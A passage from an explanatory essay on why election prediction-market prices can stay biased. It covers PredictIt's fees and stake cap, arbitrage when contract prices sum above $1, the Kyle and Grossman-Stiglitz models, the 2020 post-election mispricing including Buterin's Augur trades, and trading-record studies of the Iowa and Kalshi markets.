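So far the example has ignored fees. As of 2020, PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning contract and 5% of any money a trader withdrew. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and an informed trader correctly estimates that it has a 70% chance of paying out. The trader can stake at most $850, which buys about 1,417 contracts.

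| | If the event happens (70%) | If it doesn't (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | $1,416.67 | $0 | $991.67 |
| After the 10% fee on profit | $1,360.00 | $0 | $952.00 |
| After the 5% fee on withdrawal | $1,292.00 | $0 | $904.40 |
| Gain or loss on $850 | $442.00 | −$850.00 | $54.40 |

The expected gain is $142 before fees and about $54 after. A ten-cent error in an election price is large, and finding it might take days of work on polls and past results. Even a trader who found it in five hours would earn only about $11 an hour on average, with a 30% chance of losing the whole stake.

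The withdrawal fee hurts newcomers most. A regular trader who leaves the money in the account for the next bet expects $102, and pays the 5% only once, after many bets. The cap applied to each contract separately, so a forecaster whose model found the same error in 30 races could stake $25,500 and expect to make about $3,060 before the withdrawal fee. Someone who could use one piece of research on many contracts therefore had much more to gain than someone who knew a great deal about a single race.

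A $500,000 position on the same error, at the same price, would have an expected gain of about $83,000. Kalshi's trading fee, by the formula given earlier, would take $14,000, leaving about $69,000. This assumes the market could absorb the whole order at 60 cents, and many couldn't. In one that could, a trader could pay $20,000 for a private poll and still expect to make about $49,000. On PredictIt, about 370 newcomers would have had to split the cost of that poll to break even, assuming their orders didn't move the price.

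A cap on bet size therefore reduces the number of informed traders as well as the influence of those already in the market. Siemroth's model, in which traders choose how much information to acquire, suggests why this could matter. The arithmetic doesn't show how large the effect is, because some people follow politics closely for pleasure and would be informed anyway.

Fees also leave a range of errors that nobody can profit from correcting. Buying at price p and paying both fees breaks even when the probability is

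q = p/(0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1p)).

Buying a Yes contract at 60 cents is profitable on average only if the event's probability is above 65.8%. By the same calculation, buying a No contract at 40 cents is profitable only if the probability is below 55.2%. The price could therefore stay at 60 cents with the true probability anywhere from 55.2% to 65.8%, even if every trader knew that probability.

Adding informed traders can overcome a cap on bet size, but not a fee. In the 900-and-ten market, 26 informed traders could overcome an $850 cap and bring the price back to about 52 cents. With PredictIt's fees, informed traders would have no reason to sell below 55.1 cents if they meant to withdraw their winnings, or below 52.6 cents if they meant to leave them in, however many traders there were.

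### Prices that added up to more than 100%

Mispricing is usually hard to identify because nobody knows the true probability. It is more obvious when rival candidates' prices add up to more than $1. A trader can then sell one contract on every candidate, or equivalently buy No on each. The sales bring in more than $1, and the trader owes at most $1 whoever wins. Profiting from inconsistent prices without having to forecast the outcome is called arbitrage.

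Sethi (2016), in *Fee-Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*, explained why traders didn't push prices back down to a total of $1.00 in a PredictIt market where they added up to $1.08. Buying No on all three outcomes (Democrat, Republican or anyone else) cost $1.96. Two of the three bets were bound to win and pay $2.00, an apparent profit of 4 cents. But PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning bet and gave no credit for the losing one. If neither major party won, the trader would gain a total of 99 cents on two contracts, lose 95 cents on the third and owe nearly 10 cents in fees, for a net loss of about 6 cents.

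The distortion was greatest when one outcome was very unlikely. In a market with two outcomes, prices of 53 cents each couldn't last, because traders could bet against both for 94 cents and collect $1, less a fee of a little over 5 cents, whichever outcome won. Prices of 99 and 10 cents could last indefinitely. Betting against both cost 91 cents, but if the less likely outcome occurred, the winning bet gained 99 cents, and the fee on that gain took the whole 9-cent surplus.

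Stershic and Gujral give the general condition. If S is the sum of the highest bids for all candidates and m is the lowest of those bids, selling one contract on each earns at least

S − 1 − 0.1(S − m).

A trader who bets against every candidate does worst when the cheapest one wins, because PredictIt's fee then applies to the profits on all the more expensive ones. If the cheapest candidate trades at 1 cent, the lowest price PredictIt allowed, the sum of the prices, S, must exceed $1.11 for the trade to guarantee a profit.

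On 6 April 2016, the bids for eight possible presidents added up to $1.21. A trader who sold one of each would make at least 9.1 cents per set after the profit fee, and one who sold slightly more of the favourites could make 13.0 cents. Selling Joe Biden, the cheapest candidate, meant buying No contracts at 98 cents each. The $850 cap allowed only 867 of them, so the trader had to stop at about 867 sets and could make at most about $113.

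Betting against Biden alone was even less attractive. He wasn't running, but someone certain he would lose could stake $850 and, seven months later, clear only $15.61 after the profit fee. A newcomer who then withdrew everything would be about $28 worse off than at the start. With 21 candidates in PredictIt's market for the Republican nomination, overpricing of a cent or two on each hopeless candidate could add up.

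Large-scale arbitrage had been profitable on Intrade, which had no such cap. Sethi reports that the site's most active account in the 2012 presidential cycle traded close to four million contracts for a profit of $62,000, or about a cent and a half per contract. The account typically sold several candidates' contracts in the same instant, which means a program was placing the trades. At that margin, a trader limited to 867 sets would earn too little to justify writing the program.

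PredictIt once had another rule that discouraged arbitrage, which required traders to put up the full cost of every contract even when their bets partly cancelled out. Under that rule, selling the eight candidates at the April 2016 prices would have tied up $6.79 per set, for a guaranteed 9.1 cents when the market closed. In October 2015, PredictIt linked the contracts within a market, so that traders put up only the most they could lose across all of them. When the arbitrage was profitable, traders got the profit at once and could use the same money to repeat the trade until they reached the cap.

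Price sums fell steeply at that point. In a regression on 3,592 daily observations from eight PredictIt markets, Stershic and Gujral estimate that linking reduced the arbitrage profit by 55 cents per set, controlling for trading volume and the number of candidates. Since this is a before-and-after comparison during one campaign, other factors may have caused some of the fall, but the drop was so large and sudden that linking probably caused most of it.

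The regression also linked heavier trading to worse prices. Days with ten times the volume had arbitrage profits about 2.4 cents higher, all else equal. In the markets on who would become Donald Trump's secretaries of state and defense, the prices added up to more than $1 specifically on the busiest days. Stershic and Gujral suggest that noise trading (buying for reasons unrelated to information) and the cap may explain this. A burst of excited buying brings in new money, while traders who have already sold $850 worth can't sell any more.

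### PredictIt and Iowa

The Iowa Electronic Markets had a lower cap, $500 for a trader's whole account, but took no share of profits and charged only a one-time $5 deposit fee. Stershic and Gujral counted the days on which each market's prices were out of line. The table's last column shows the number of days when a trader could have made more than 5 cents per set after any fee on profit.

| Market | Days observed | Prices added up to more than $1.05 | Arbitrage profit above 5 cents |
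|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, 2016 presidency | 782 | 717 | 491 |
| PredictIt, 2016 Republican nomination | 664 | 527 | 407 |
| PredictIt, 2020 presidency (to January 2020) | 462 | 397 | 28 |
| PredictIt, 2020 Democratic nomination (to January 2020) | 462 | 386 | 136 |
| Iowa, 2016 presidency | 707 | 12 | 12 |
| Iowa, 2016 Republican nomination | 176 | 23 | 23 |

The total of Iowa's prices never stayed 5 cents away from $1 for more than four days in a row, while in PredictIt's presidential market a gap that large lasted 698 days. Iowa also had a low cap on bets, so a low cap doesn't by itself make prices add up to more than $1.

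The cap may still have done harm, because Iowa's cap hardly restricted arbitrage. A trader there could buy a complete set of contracts from the exchange for $1, sell the contracts separately for $1.06, and end up with 6 cents and the whole $500 allowance free for the next round. A PredictIt trader had to keep the contracts until the market closed or buy them back. Three other differences could each have helped Iowa: it allowed automated trading, priced contracts in tenths of a cent, and listed four Republican candidates plus a "rest of field" contract where PredictIt listed 21.

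The 2020 presidential market offers better evidence about the fee. Its prices added up to more than $1.05 on 86% of days, but after the profit fee, an arbitrage worth more than 5 cents existed on only 6% of them. If the cap had been the main obstacle, traders would have reached it and left large after-fee profits behind. Instead, they sold until the fee made further selling unprofitable, and there were apparently enough of them to do so even with a limit of $850 each.

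The fee doesn't explain all of the unclaimed profit, since more than 5 cents remained after the fee on 29% of days in the 2020 Democratic nomination market. That market had many candidates, and selling all of them by hand was tedious. The cap and the 5,000-trader limit may also have contributed. Some of the profits may not have been real, since Stershic and Gujral had to estimate bids from closing prices and couldn't see how many contracts were on offer.

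Sethi proposed charging the 10% fee on a trader's net profit across the linked contracts, and Stershic and Gujral proposed the same remedy. Arbitrageurs would then profit whenever the prices summed to more than $1, and would keep 90% of that profit. The exchange could have done this without changing the cap.

The fee is the main reason prices add up to too much, but the main reason for a biased forecast may well be different. In the 900-and-ten market with an $850 cap, Yes costs 59.4 cents and No costs 40.6. These prices add up to exactly $1, so an arbitrageur has no trade to make, yet the forecast is more than nine points off. Correcting it requires taking a position and holding it, and for that kind of trade Iowa's $500 limit is stricter than the $850 cap. If ten informed traders each put $500 into that market, the price of Yes would be 61.6 cents.

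Comparing accuracy would test the cap more directly. Crane and Strumpf found that PredictIt's forecasts of the 2024 presidential race were less accurate than those of the uncapped markets, but PredictIt also had unusually high fees, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cap from that of the fees. For the cap's effect on prices, they refer to a working paper by Eric Zitzewitz of Dartmouth College, *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency: The Case of Predictit* (2026), but don't give its estimates. Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop traders from correcting a price they know to be wrong. PredictIt's rules created several of these limits, but a trader with no cap and low fees still faces others.

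## Why informed traders leave some biased prices alone

When partisans overpay for a contract, anyone with a better estimate can profit by selling to them, so partisan bets should attract informed traders. If they always did, biased prices in large markets would never last. Two well-known models of financial markets show when this reasoning holds, but both leave out costs that can stop a trader from correcting a price he or she knows is wrong.

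### How uninformed traders pay for research

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a market with three kinds of trader. One informed trader knows what the contract is worth, v. Noise traders buy or sell a random number of contracts, u, which averages zero. Market makers see only the total order, x + u, where x is the informed trader's part. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of v given that total, which leads to the rule

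p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = s/(2σ).

Here p₀ is the starting price, s is the standard deviation of the contract's value around that price, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise orders. The slope λ is the measure Tsang and Yang estimated for Polymarket.

The informed trader expects to earn x(v − p₀ − λx), which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). Kyle (2023) describes this as half the quantity that would put all the information into the price. A bigger order would earn less because it would raise the price the trader pays for every contract.

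Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, s is 10 cents and σ is 10,000 contracts. Then buying 2,000 extra contracts raises the price by one cent. An informed trader who knows that the contract is worth 60 cents buys 10,000, which raises the price to 55 cents on average, and expects to earn $500. If she bought 20,000, the price would rise to 60 cents on average and she would expect no profit.

Doubling the noise also doubles the market's depth. The informed trader now buys 20,000 contracts and expects to earn $1,000, but the price still averages 55 cents. More noise makes the information more valuable to the trader, but half of it still reaches the price in a single round of trading. When Kyle let the trader spread the order over many rounds, all the information reached the price by the end.

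The price improves further if the larger profit attracts competitors. By the same algebra, when n traders all know the contract's value, the price reflects n/(n + 1) of their information. Suppose the research costs each trader $400. In the smaller market, one trader can expect to make $500 from it, but two would make only about $236 each, so only one does the research. With twice the noise, two traders can expect about $471 each, but three would make only about $289 each, so two do the research and the price averages 56.7 cents.

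This is the most favourable case for the claim about large markets, and it depends on informed traders who don't mind risk. To keep up with the noise, the trader in the example had to double a position that could lose everything. Kyle notes that extra noise would make prices less accurate if the informed trader were risk-averse.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) assumes that all traders are averse to risk and that each chooses whether to pay for research or just learn what the price reveals. If the price reflected all the research, traders who had paid for it would do no better than those who hadn't, so they would stop paying. But if nobody paid, the price would reflect no research, and someone could profit by doing some. So the market settles where enough error remains in the price to cover the cost of finding it.

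In the paper's main example, more noise makes the price less accurate at first, but it also draws in enough informed traders to restore the original accuracy. The price would become more accurate if research were cheaper or better, or if traders were more willing to take risks. If an election market works this way, a tenfold increase in casual betting would leave the price about as accurate as before, once informed traders had responded.

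The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same point about prediction markets in *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (2024), crediting it to Josh Miller. He added that informed bettors' winnings must also cover the exchange's fees. Gelman doubts that elections attract many bettors who are easy to beat, since any casual bettor can look up the polling averages and the professionals may not know much more than that.

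### Why partisan orders aren't noise

The noise traders in Kyle's model are as likely to sell as to buy, whereas a candidate's supporters mostly buy. This doesn't distort the price if market makers know how much net buying to expect. If supporters always buy 10,000 more contracts than they sell, market makers can ignore the first 10,000 contracts of net buying and treat only the rest as possible news.

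If nobody expects those 10,000 purchases, they raise the price in the smaller market from 50 cents to 55. An informed trader who knows that the contract is worth 50 cents, and recognises the buyers as partisans, will sell 5,000. The trader stops there because selling more would lower the price received on every contract. The price ends up 2.5 cents too high and the trader earns $125, which wouldn't cover the research.

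Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added a trader with a preferred price to a model like Kyle's. The trader's average lean had no effect on prices, and greater uncertainty about the lean could make prices more accurate because it raised informed traders' profits. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that an extra biased order pushes the price the wrong way once everyone else has decided what to do. But if other traders expect biased orders, more of them will have done the research needed to profit from those orders.

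For an election, a lot depends on how well traders can form that expectation. They have to judge enthusiasm for this year's candidates, with only one presidential election every four years to learn from. In the forecasting contest that Bossaerts and colleagues studied, the traders whom their method didn't identify as informed had, as a group, about the same effect on prices as random noise. But probably few of the topics in that contest had supporters the way a presidential candidate does.

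### What a correction costs

Both models also assume that a trader can hold a position until it pays without worrying about the exchange. A contract that costs 90 cents and is almost certain to pay $1 returns 11.1% if it pays, whether that takes six weeks or two years.

| Expected annual return on a 90-cent contract | Settles in six weeks | Settles in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay, no fees | 149% | 5.4% |
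| Certain to pay, 5% fee on winnings | 139% | 5.1% |
| Certain to pay, PredictIt's fees on profit and withdrawal | 46% | 2.2% |
| 3% chance of losing the stake, no fees | 91% | 3.8% |

If a savings account pays 4% a year, a certain dollar in two years is worth 92.5 cents today, so lost interest accounts for most of the ten-cent discount on the two-year contract, but for only half a cent of the discount on the six-week contract. A $10,000 stake in the six-week contract earns $1,111 once, though, and the annualized return overstates what a trader can make in a year because nobody can find a bet like this nine times a year.

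Exchanges can remove much of the cost of waiting by paying interest on the money behind open positions. According to a reader's comment on an essay by the political writer Richard Hanania (2026), Kalshi does this and Polymarket sometimes does. The interest could make it worthwhile for a trader to correct a small error in a contract with two years to run.

The remaining costs are harder to estimate. In *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, Rothschild and Pennock (2012) estimated them for traders who bought a contract on one exchange, Intrade or Betfair, and sold the same contract on the other. Betfair took 2% to 5% of winnings, and forgone interest was at most about 1% because rates were very low at the time. Together these cost a small trader no more than 6 cents per $1 contract, and about 3 cents when the price was near 50 cents. They also cautiously assumed a 1% chance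 that the two exchanges would settle the bet differently.

Prices often differed by more than that. On the afternoon of 3 October 2012, a trader could buy a contract on Mitt Romney winning the presidency for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell it for 29.8 cents on Intrade. Obama's prices on the two exchanges differed by more than 6 cents on over half the days in September. Currency risk may have deterred some traders, and Rothschild and Pennock thought very few people regularly kept accounts on both sites.

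The potential profits were also small. On 16 August, a trader could have used the best visible offers to buy about 5,000 Obama contracts on Intrade at 57 cents and sell them on Betfair at 63.3, earning roughly $320 before fees on about $4,700 of capital. After placing about $3,000 of test trades, Rothschild and Pennock concluded that hidden orders made the real opportunity around ten times larger than the visible one. A profit of a few thousand dollars would still probably attract hobbyists more than hedge funds.

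A wrong price can also move further from the correct one before it corrects. The gaps between Intrade and Betfair tended to widen as the 2012 election approached, so a trader who had bet on them closing would have shown a loss for a while. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) made this risk famous. Professionals mostly trade with other people's money, and clients who see losses may withdraw it just when the mispricing is largest. Prediction markets partly limit this risk because contracts settle at $1 or nothing on a roughly known date, so a trader who has paid in full without borrowing can wait for settlement.

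Traders who borrow to bet against a biased price can lose money on paper even when they are right about the outcome. After the 2020 election, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX listed a contract on Trump being president on 1 February 2021, and let customers trade it with only part of the money upfront. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *2020 election prediction markets versus polling modeling* reported its price as 14.2 cents, and later as 16 cents, which the commenter thought looked insane. A trader who had sold at 14.2 cents with a deposit of 9 cents per contract would have lost a fifth of the deposit on paper when the price reached 16 cents.

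Another comment there called the risk of FTX failing or losing customers' money "extremely low". FTX collapsed two years later. This contract had long since settled, but the collapse suggests that even attentive traders could badly misjudge an exchange's safety.

Finally, the whole stake depends on one event. By the Kelly criterion, a trader who is 97% sure that a 90-cent contract will pay out should put 70% of their money into it. Hardly anyone would do that for a gain of 11%, knowing that the 97% might be wrong. A trader with $100,000 who risks at most 5% of it on any one event earns no more than $556 if the contract pays out.

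### After the 2020 election

On 7 November 2020, four days after the vote, almost every major news organisation declared Joe Biden the winner of the presidential election. Trump's legal challenges failed. Yet well into December, according to Asterisk, contracts on Biden winning Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Pennsylvania still cost about 90 cents, even though all four states had certified his win. People had bet more than a billion dollars on the election.

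| Contract | Price of a bet on Trump | When |
|---|---|---|
| Betfair, next president | 5.5 cents | Some time after the networks' call |
| PredictIt, next president | Over 10 cents | The same day as the Betfair price |
| States certified for Biden | About 10 cents | Deep into December |
| PredictIt, Trump by 280 or more electoral votes | Up to 9 cents | Late November |
| FTX, Trump president on 1 February | 14.2, then 16 cents | Some time after the election |
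| Augur, Trump wins | About 15 to 18 cents, then 12 | To 11 December, then after it |

PredictIt's fees explain a good part of its prices. A newcomer who planned to withdraw the winnings would lose money buying Biden shares above 94.5 cents, even if certain that Biden had won. At 90 cents, the bet became unattractive if the newcomer saw a 4.3% chance that Biden had lost or that the market would settle against him. PredictIt also capped stakes, so traders who had bet the maximum on Biden couldn't buy more.

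Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, had neither the cap nor PredictIt's fees, but its price was further off. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes trading there in HackerNoon's *How to predict market behaviour based on elections*. In September, a token that would pay $1 if Trump lost cost about 52 cents, in line with PredictIt. Buterin had heard people blame PredictIt's limits and fees for overrating Trump, so he wondered why a market without them had the same price. Friends answered that few people who knew about politics had easy access to cryptocurrency. Buterin wasn't sure, and bet $2,000 against Trump.

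After the election the token stayed near 85 cents for over a month, and even dipped to 82 as Trump's lawsuits failed. On 11 December the Supreme Court rejected the attempt to overturn the vote, and the price rose only to 88. Buterin had been buying since November. He spent $308,249 on more than 367,000 tokens and made a profit of $56,803.

An 18% profit in about two months is a rate of 175% a year, but Buterin had more than $308,249 tied up. To avoid selling ether, Ethereum's currency, he borrowed dollar-linked tokens and put up over $3 of ether for every $1 borrowed, which committed about $1 million in all. He estimated the return at about 35% a year after allowing for a 3% chance that Augur would fail, which didn't excite people used to that year's gains in cryptocurrency.

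The market had no cap, but it had so little depth that Buterin could usually spend only $5,000 to $10,000 at a time before the price became unfavourable, and only about $1,000 by the most obvious route. Trump's supporters needed only about $60,000 to take the other side of Buterin's $308,249, because a bet on Trump cost so little per contract. Similarly, at a price of 10 cents, opponents must put up $9 to match every $1 from supporters.

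Buterin at first suspected that people stayed away because they feared a fault in Augur's software or a dishonest settlement. He changed his mind because of the price of a third token, which paid out if the market was declared invalid. The token stayed below 2 cents, so anyone who expected an attack could have bought it for a possible fiftyfold gain, but few did. This is good evidence that traders didn't expect an "invalid" ruling, but weaker evidence that they didn't fear theft, since a thief who emptied the system would have left that token worthless too. However, the same people were putting money into other untested blockchain schemes for returns of 5% to 8% a year.

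The remaining explanations for why informed traders stayed out were the difficulty of the trade, the capital it required, and what Buterin calls excessive humility. Many clever people assumed that if nobody else had taken the bet, there must be a good reason. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' model, this deference to the market price gives a trader's money less influence on the price.

The prices may not have been wrong. Sethi's *Predicting rare events* defends the odds of about one in eight that PredictIt gave Trump in late November. The events of 6 January showed that people close to Trump were making an organised attempt to keep him in power, and some of them may have had accounts on PredictIt. On this view, the odds reflected inside knowledge of a real danger.

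There was a real danger that the result would be overturned, so a price slightly below $1 for Biden was reasonable. But traders pricing in that danger should have bet on a narrow Trump victory. According to Asterisk, most of the money bet against Biden in PredictIt's market on the margin of victory went on Trump winning by 280 or more electoral votes. That would have required reversing the result in states like California, which Biden had won easily, and the Trump campaign wasn't contesting enough results to make such a margin possible. It is hard to explain why traders paid up to 9 cents for that contract except by loyalty or fantasy.

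Betfair's price supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that its rules settled the bet on the projected winner, so it should not have mattered whether Trump stayed in office, though if he had, both sides would have claimed the money. Betfair was also the deepest of these markets and the most accurate. But Augur's price was further off than PredictIt's, even though PredictIt capped bets and Augur did not. Having no cap did little good on Augur because few people could use the exchange and $10,000 was enough to move the price.

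### Whose money grows in a famous election

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader, bet against Trump in 2020 and placed most of the money after the election was over. Mowshowitz argues that big events make prices worse. Careful bettors stake only somewhat more on a Super Bowl than on an ordinary game with equally inaccurate odds, while partisans and casual gamblers turn up in far greater numbers. Presidential elections are also too rare for losses to drive partisans out.

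In the 900-and-ten market, for example, if the partisans' money grew tenfold and the informed traders' money only doubled, the price would rise from 52.3 cents to 57.1 cents, although the true probability was still 50%. The price would be about three times as far from the true probability, even though the market had more than three times as much money in it.

Mowshowitz was reasoning from experience and had not counted who held the money. He thought the best-informed bettors had larger and more convenient markets to trade in, and that those who did bet on Biden had mostly staked all they were willing to by election night, just as Trump's supporters saw a chance to buy cheaply. He qualified the argument in the comments, saying that a World Cup match with true odds of 65 to 35 might trade at 60 or 70, but not far beyond, because even casual bettors have a rough idea of the odds. He thought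 bettors lacked that rough idea in elections.

One sportsbook's odds from 2020 fit the argument. Asterisk reports that MyBookie gave Trump a 53% chance of winning the presidency but gave Biden 69% in Wisconsin, 66% in Pennsylvania and 60% in Arizona. Most state contracts drew about a tenth as much betting as national ones, so partisans may have distorted the national contract and left the state ones to people who had studied them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a bookmaker's odds include its margin and Biden could have been the favourite in each state without being the favourite to win all the states he needed.

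In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that most prediction markets attract too little money from careless traders. They sort traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade on better analysis. Stock markets can support thousands of sharps because savers keep bringing in money and accept slightly worse prices in return for an easy way to invest. Savers can share in company profits by buying stocks, but they have no reason to use a prediction market, where bettors as a group lose money to fees. Paying interest on deposits wouldn't change this, since savers can earn interest at a bank without betting.

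Gamblers want quick results. One day in March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. For the 2020 election, 42% of the money traded before the vote came in the last week. An informed trader who spots an error in April may therefore have few people to bet against until late October. Small markets can also offer less profit even when the trader's advantage is larger. A 10% advantage in a $50 million market is worth $5 million, while a 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million.

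They expected gamblers to stay away from most subjects, which has turned out to be wrong. Hanania writes that trading has exploded since the middle of 2025, largely on questions that settle fast. Savers still haven't joined. Informed traders can therefore win much more money from careless traders than before, but mostly in contracts that settle quickly.

A price can stay biased when there are too few partisans or too many. When there are few, informed traders may not win enough from them to cover the cost of their research. A large number of partisans can buy more than informed traders are willing to sell, because real traders commit only a limited sum to any one event. This second problem can't arise in Kyle's model, where a single informed trader has unlimited funds and no fear of loss.

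Sethi argues, by contrast, that a slanted price attracts people with the opposite view. Buterin entered the market this way in 2020, after hearing others call the odds on Trump irrational. But it took someone with about $1 million to commit, inside knowledge of the technology and a taste for experiments, and Augur's price was still 88 cents in mid-December.

Such bargains have not disappeared. Buterin later made $70,000 in a year on Polymarket by betting that "crazy things won't happen", according to DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket*. ForkLog reports that he started with $440,000, which would make his return about 16%. One trader's good year may be partly luck, but his method was hardly secret, and he had already used it against Trump's supporters in 2020.

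## Which traders are partisan and which set the price: the trading records

Buterin published an account of his own trades, but finding out who usually sets a market's price requires the exchange's records for every trader and some sign of which candidate each one prefers. Researchers have used such records to test the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that most traders in an election market may be biased, but that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. If so, a market made up mostly of partisans could still forecast well.

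### Iowa in 1988

*Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) proposed the hypothesis to explain the success of the first Iowa market. The market had 192 traders, all from the University of Iowa, who invested $4,967, or about $26 each. A contract paid $2.50 times a candidate's share of the popular vote, so its price forecast the candidate's vote share rather than the probability of winning. On the eve of the election, prices put George Bush 8.1 points ahead of Michael Dukakis in the two-party vote. Bush won by 7.9 points. The last polls from six organisations had given him leads of 4.2 to 11.6 points.

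The traders were plainly partisan. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought he had done better, but only 22% of Bush's supporters agreed. They also traded on these opinions. Traders who thought Bush had won the first debate raised Bush's share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.0. On an average day, 62% of the Bush supporters trading in Bush shares were net buyers, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters.

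To find the marginal traders, Forsythe and colleagues looked for people who posted offers close to the market price. A trader qualified by doing one of two things on at least three days in the last three weeks: ending the day with an offer within two cents of the last price, or having another trader accept an offer. Twenty-two people qualified. (The researchers left out one more, who had sold all his Bush and Dukakis shares to buy worthless Jesse Jackson ones and "send a message to Jesse".)

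| | 22 marginal traders | 170 others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 68% |
| Favoured Bush in the first survey | 50% | 43% |
| Average investment | $56 | $21 |
| Median return | 9.6% | 0% |
| Median return, last three weeks | 11.6% | 0% |

On 52 of the 64 days without big news, the marginal traders bought when the price fell and sold when it rose, which tends to steady a price. On three of the four days when the price moved sharply, they traded in the direction of the move. Their profits were tiny, about $5 (9.6% of $56). If these traders did keep the price accurate, they did it for very little money, which would count against the view that only large stakes attract good traders.

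The trading records fit a moderate bias among the marginal traders about as well as they fit no bias. Among the other 170 traders, Bush's supporters as a group bought a net 1.2 Bush shares a day, while Dukakis's supporters sold a net 1.5. Among the marginal traders, Bush's supporters bought 0.1 and Dukakis's sold 0.5, a difference that could easily be chance. In Dukakis shares, however, the two camps of marginal traders were 2.5 shares a day apart, almost as far as the 3.0 separating the camps among the other traders. That gap isn't statistically significant either, because the marginal traders' purchases varied so much from day to day. They also traded more, so a gap of that size is weaker evidence of bias.

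Forsythe and colleagues also considered whether the two camps' biases had cancelled out. They rejected this because Bush's supporters held only 49.7% of the money by election day, too little to match his 54% of the two-party vote. This seems too quick, because the average also depends on what each camp expected. If Bush's supporters had expected him to get 63% and Dukakis's supporters had expected him to get 43%, the average weighted by each camp's money would have been 52.9%, about one point below the result. So a market of 192 partisans with evenly divided money could have done nearly as well without any marginal traders.

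### Mistakes by people who set prices and people who accept them

Later work on Iowa looked for trades that were mistakes regardless of the trader's opinion of the candidates. In 1992 a trader could buy a pair of contracts, one on Bush and one on Clinton, from the exchange for $1. Suppose Bush contracts were on offer at 45 cents while someone was bidding 57 cents for Clinton. A trader could buy the pair and sell the Clinton contract, which would leave a Bush contract for a net cost of 43 cents, so paying 45 cents for one was a mistake.

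Oliven and Rietz (1995), in *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made*, checked 5,858 orders for errors of this kind. Traders who accepted someone else's offer made one 37.7% of the time, compared with 5.39% for traders who posted a new best offer. The published version, Oliven and Rietz (2004), concludes that traders who set prices seem more rational than those who take them, and that this can keep a market efficient despite many poor traders.

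The two error rates measure slightly different skills. Someone accepting an offer erred by overlooking a cheaper way to make the same trade, which is easy to do. Someone posting an offer erred only by giving others a sure profit, for example by bidding so high that the bids for the two contracts added up to more than $1. This difference probably explains part of the gap. Oliven and Rietz also found fewer errors among traders with more education, experience and financial knowledge, but more errors among traders from richer families, perhaps because a few lost cents mattered less to them. That is weak evidence against assuming that richer people trade more carefully.

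None of these errors is partisan, since a trader could always find the cheaper route and still buy only Bush contracts. The studies show that price setters were more careful, but not that they were better at judging elections.

*Peering into the Black Box* (Gruca and Rietz, 2023) found a similar pattern in Iowa's 2020 presidential market, where 355 traders exchanged about $71,500 worth of contracts. Offers that other traders later accepted were more rational and more profitable than other orders. But the same person often traded sensibly at one moment and carelessly at another, so the traders didn't divide neatly into rational and irrational people. A single trader kept the two candidates' prices consistent, usually to within a tenth of a cent, making 4,544 transactions over the life of the market and earning $186.52.

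A thin market can recover from an enthusiastic buyer, as that one did on 15 October 2020. A trader placed 18 orders in 20 minutes for a total of more than 16 million Biden contracts. Only 637 were for sale at prices the trader was willing to pay, and buying them for $512 raised the price from 78.2 cents to 85.0. Within two hours, other traders had undone the whole move and the contract was on offer at 77.7 cents, even though nobody could invest more than $500.

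### Kalshi's traders in 2024

The Iowa studies describe a few hundred people trading small sums. Crane and Strumpf had anonymised records for about 193,000 traders in Kalshi's election markets, from 4 October 2024 to election day. The records include each trader's age and zip code but not their party, so Crane and Strumpf inferred each trader's politics from the vote in that zip code.

Kalshi's heaviest traders lived in Democratic cities. Weighted by trading volume, the average trader's zip code had voted only 28% Republican. If the price had simply followed traders' home politics, it would have leaned towards Harris. Critics had worried that a market full of young men would lean towards Trump. Men made up 86% of the traders, and just over half of all traders were under 30, but among people who made ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did.

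Crane and Strumpf sorted the traders by how often they traded. In this table, each group's return is its profit after fees divided by the total value of its purchases and sales.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of all trading volume | Spent on the two main presidential contracts | Of that, on Trump | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | $3.4 million | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | $34.4 million | 56% | −9.6% |
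| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | $38.7 million | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | $33.0 million | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | $59.1 million | 64% | +1.5% |

The most active 0.2% of users made 79% of the volume, and Crane and Strumpf conclude that these users and the other traders with more than 100 trades set the price. The fourth column makes this less clear, because traders with 100 trades or fewer made under 7% of the volume but supplied 45% of the money spent on the two main presidential contracts. They supplied 37% across all the contracts that favoured one party. An active trader who buys and resells the same contract all day adds to the volume each time, which probably explains much of the difference. A trader's influence on the price depends on how much more they would buy or sell if the price moved, and neither volume nor money spent measures that exactly.

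Crane and Strumpf liken a single trade to a vote cast with money. Users who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56% of it. Even in zip codes that voted more than 75% Republican, these users put slightly more than half of their money on Democrats, so loyalty to Harris can't fully explain why they favored her.

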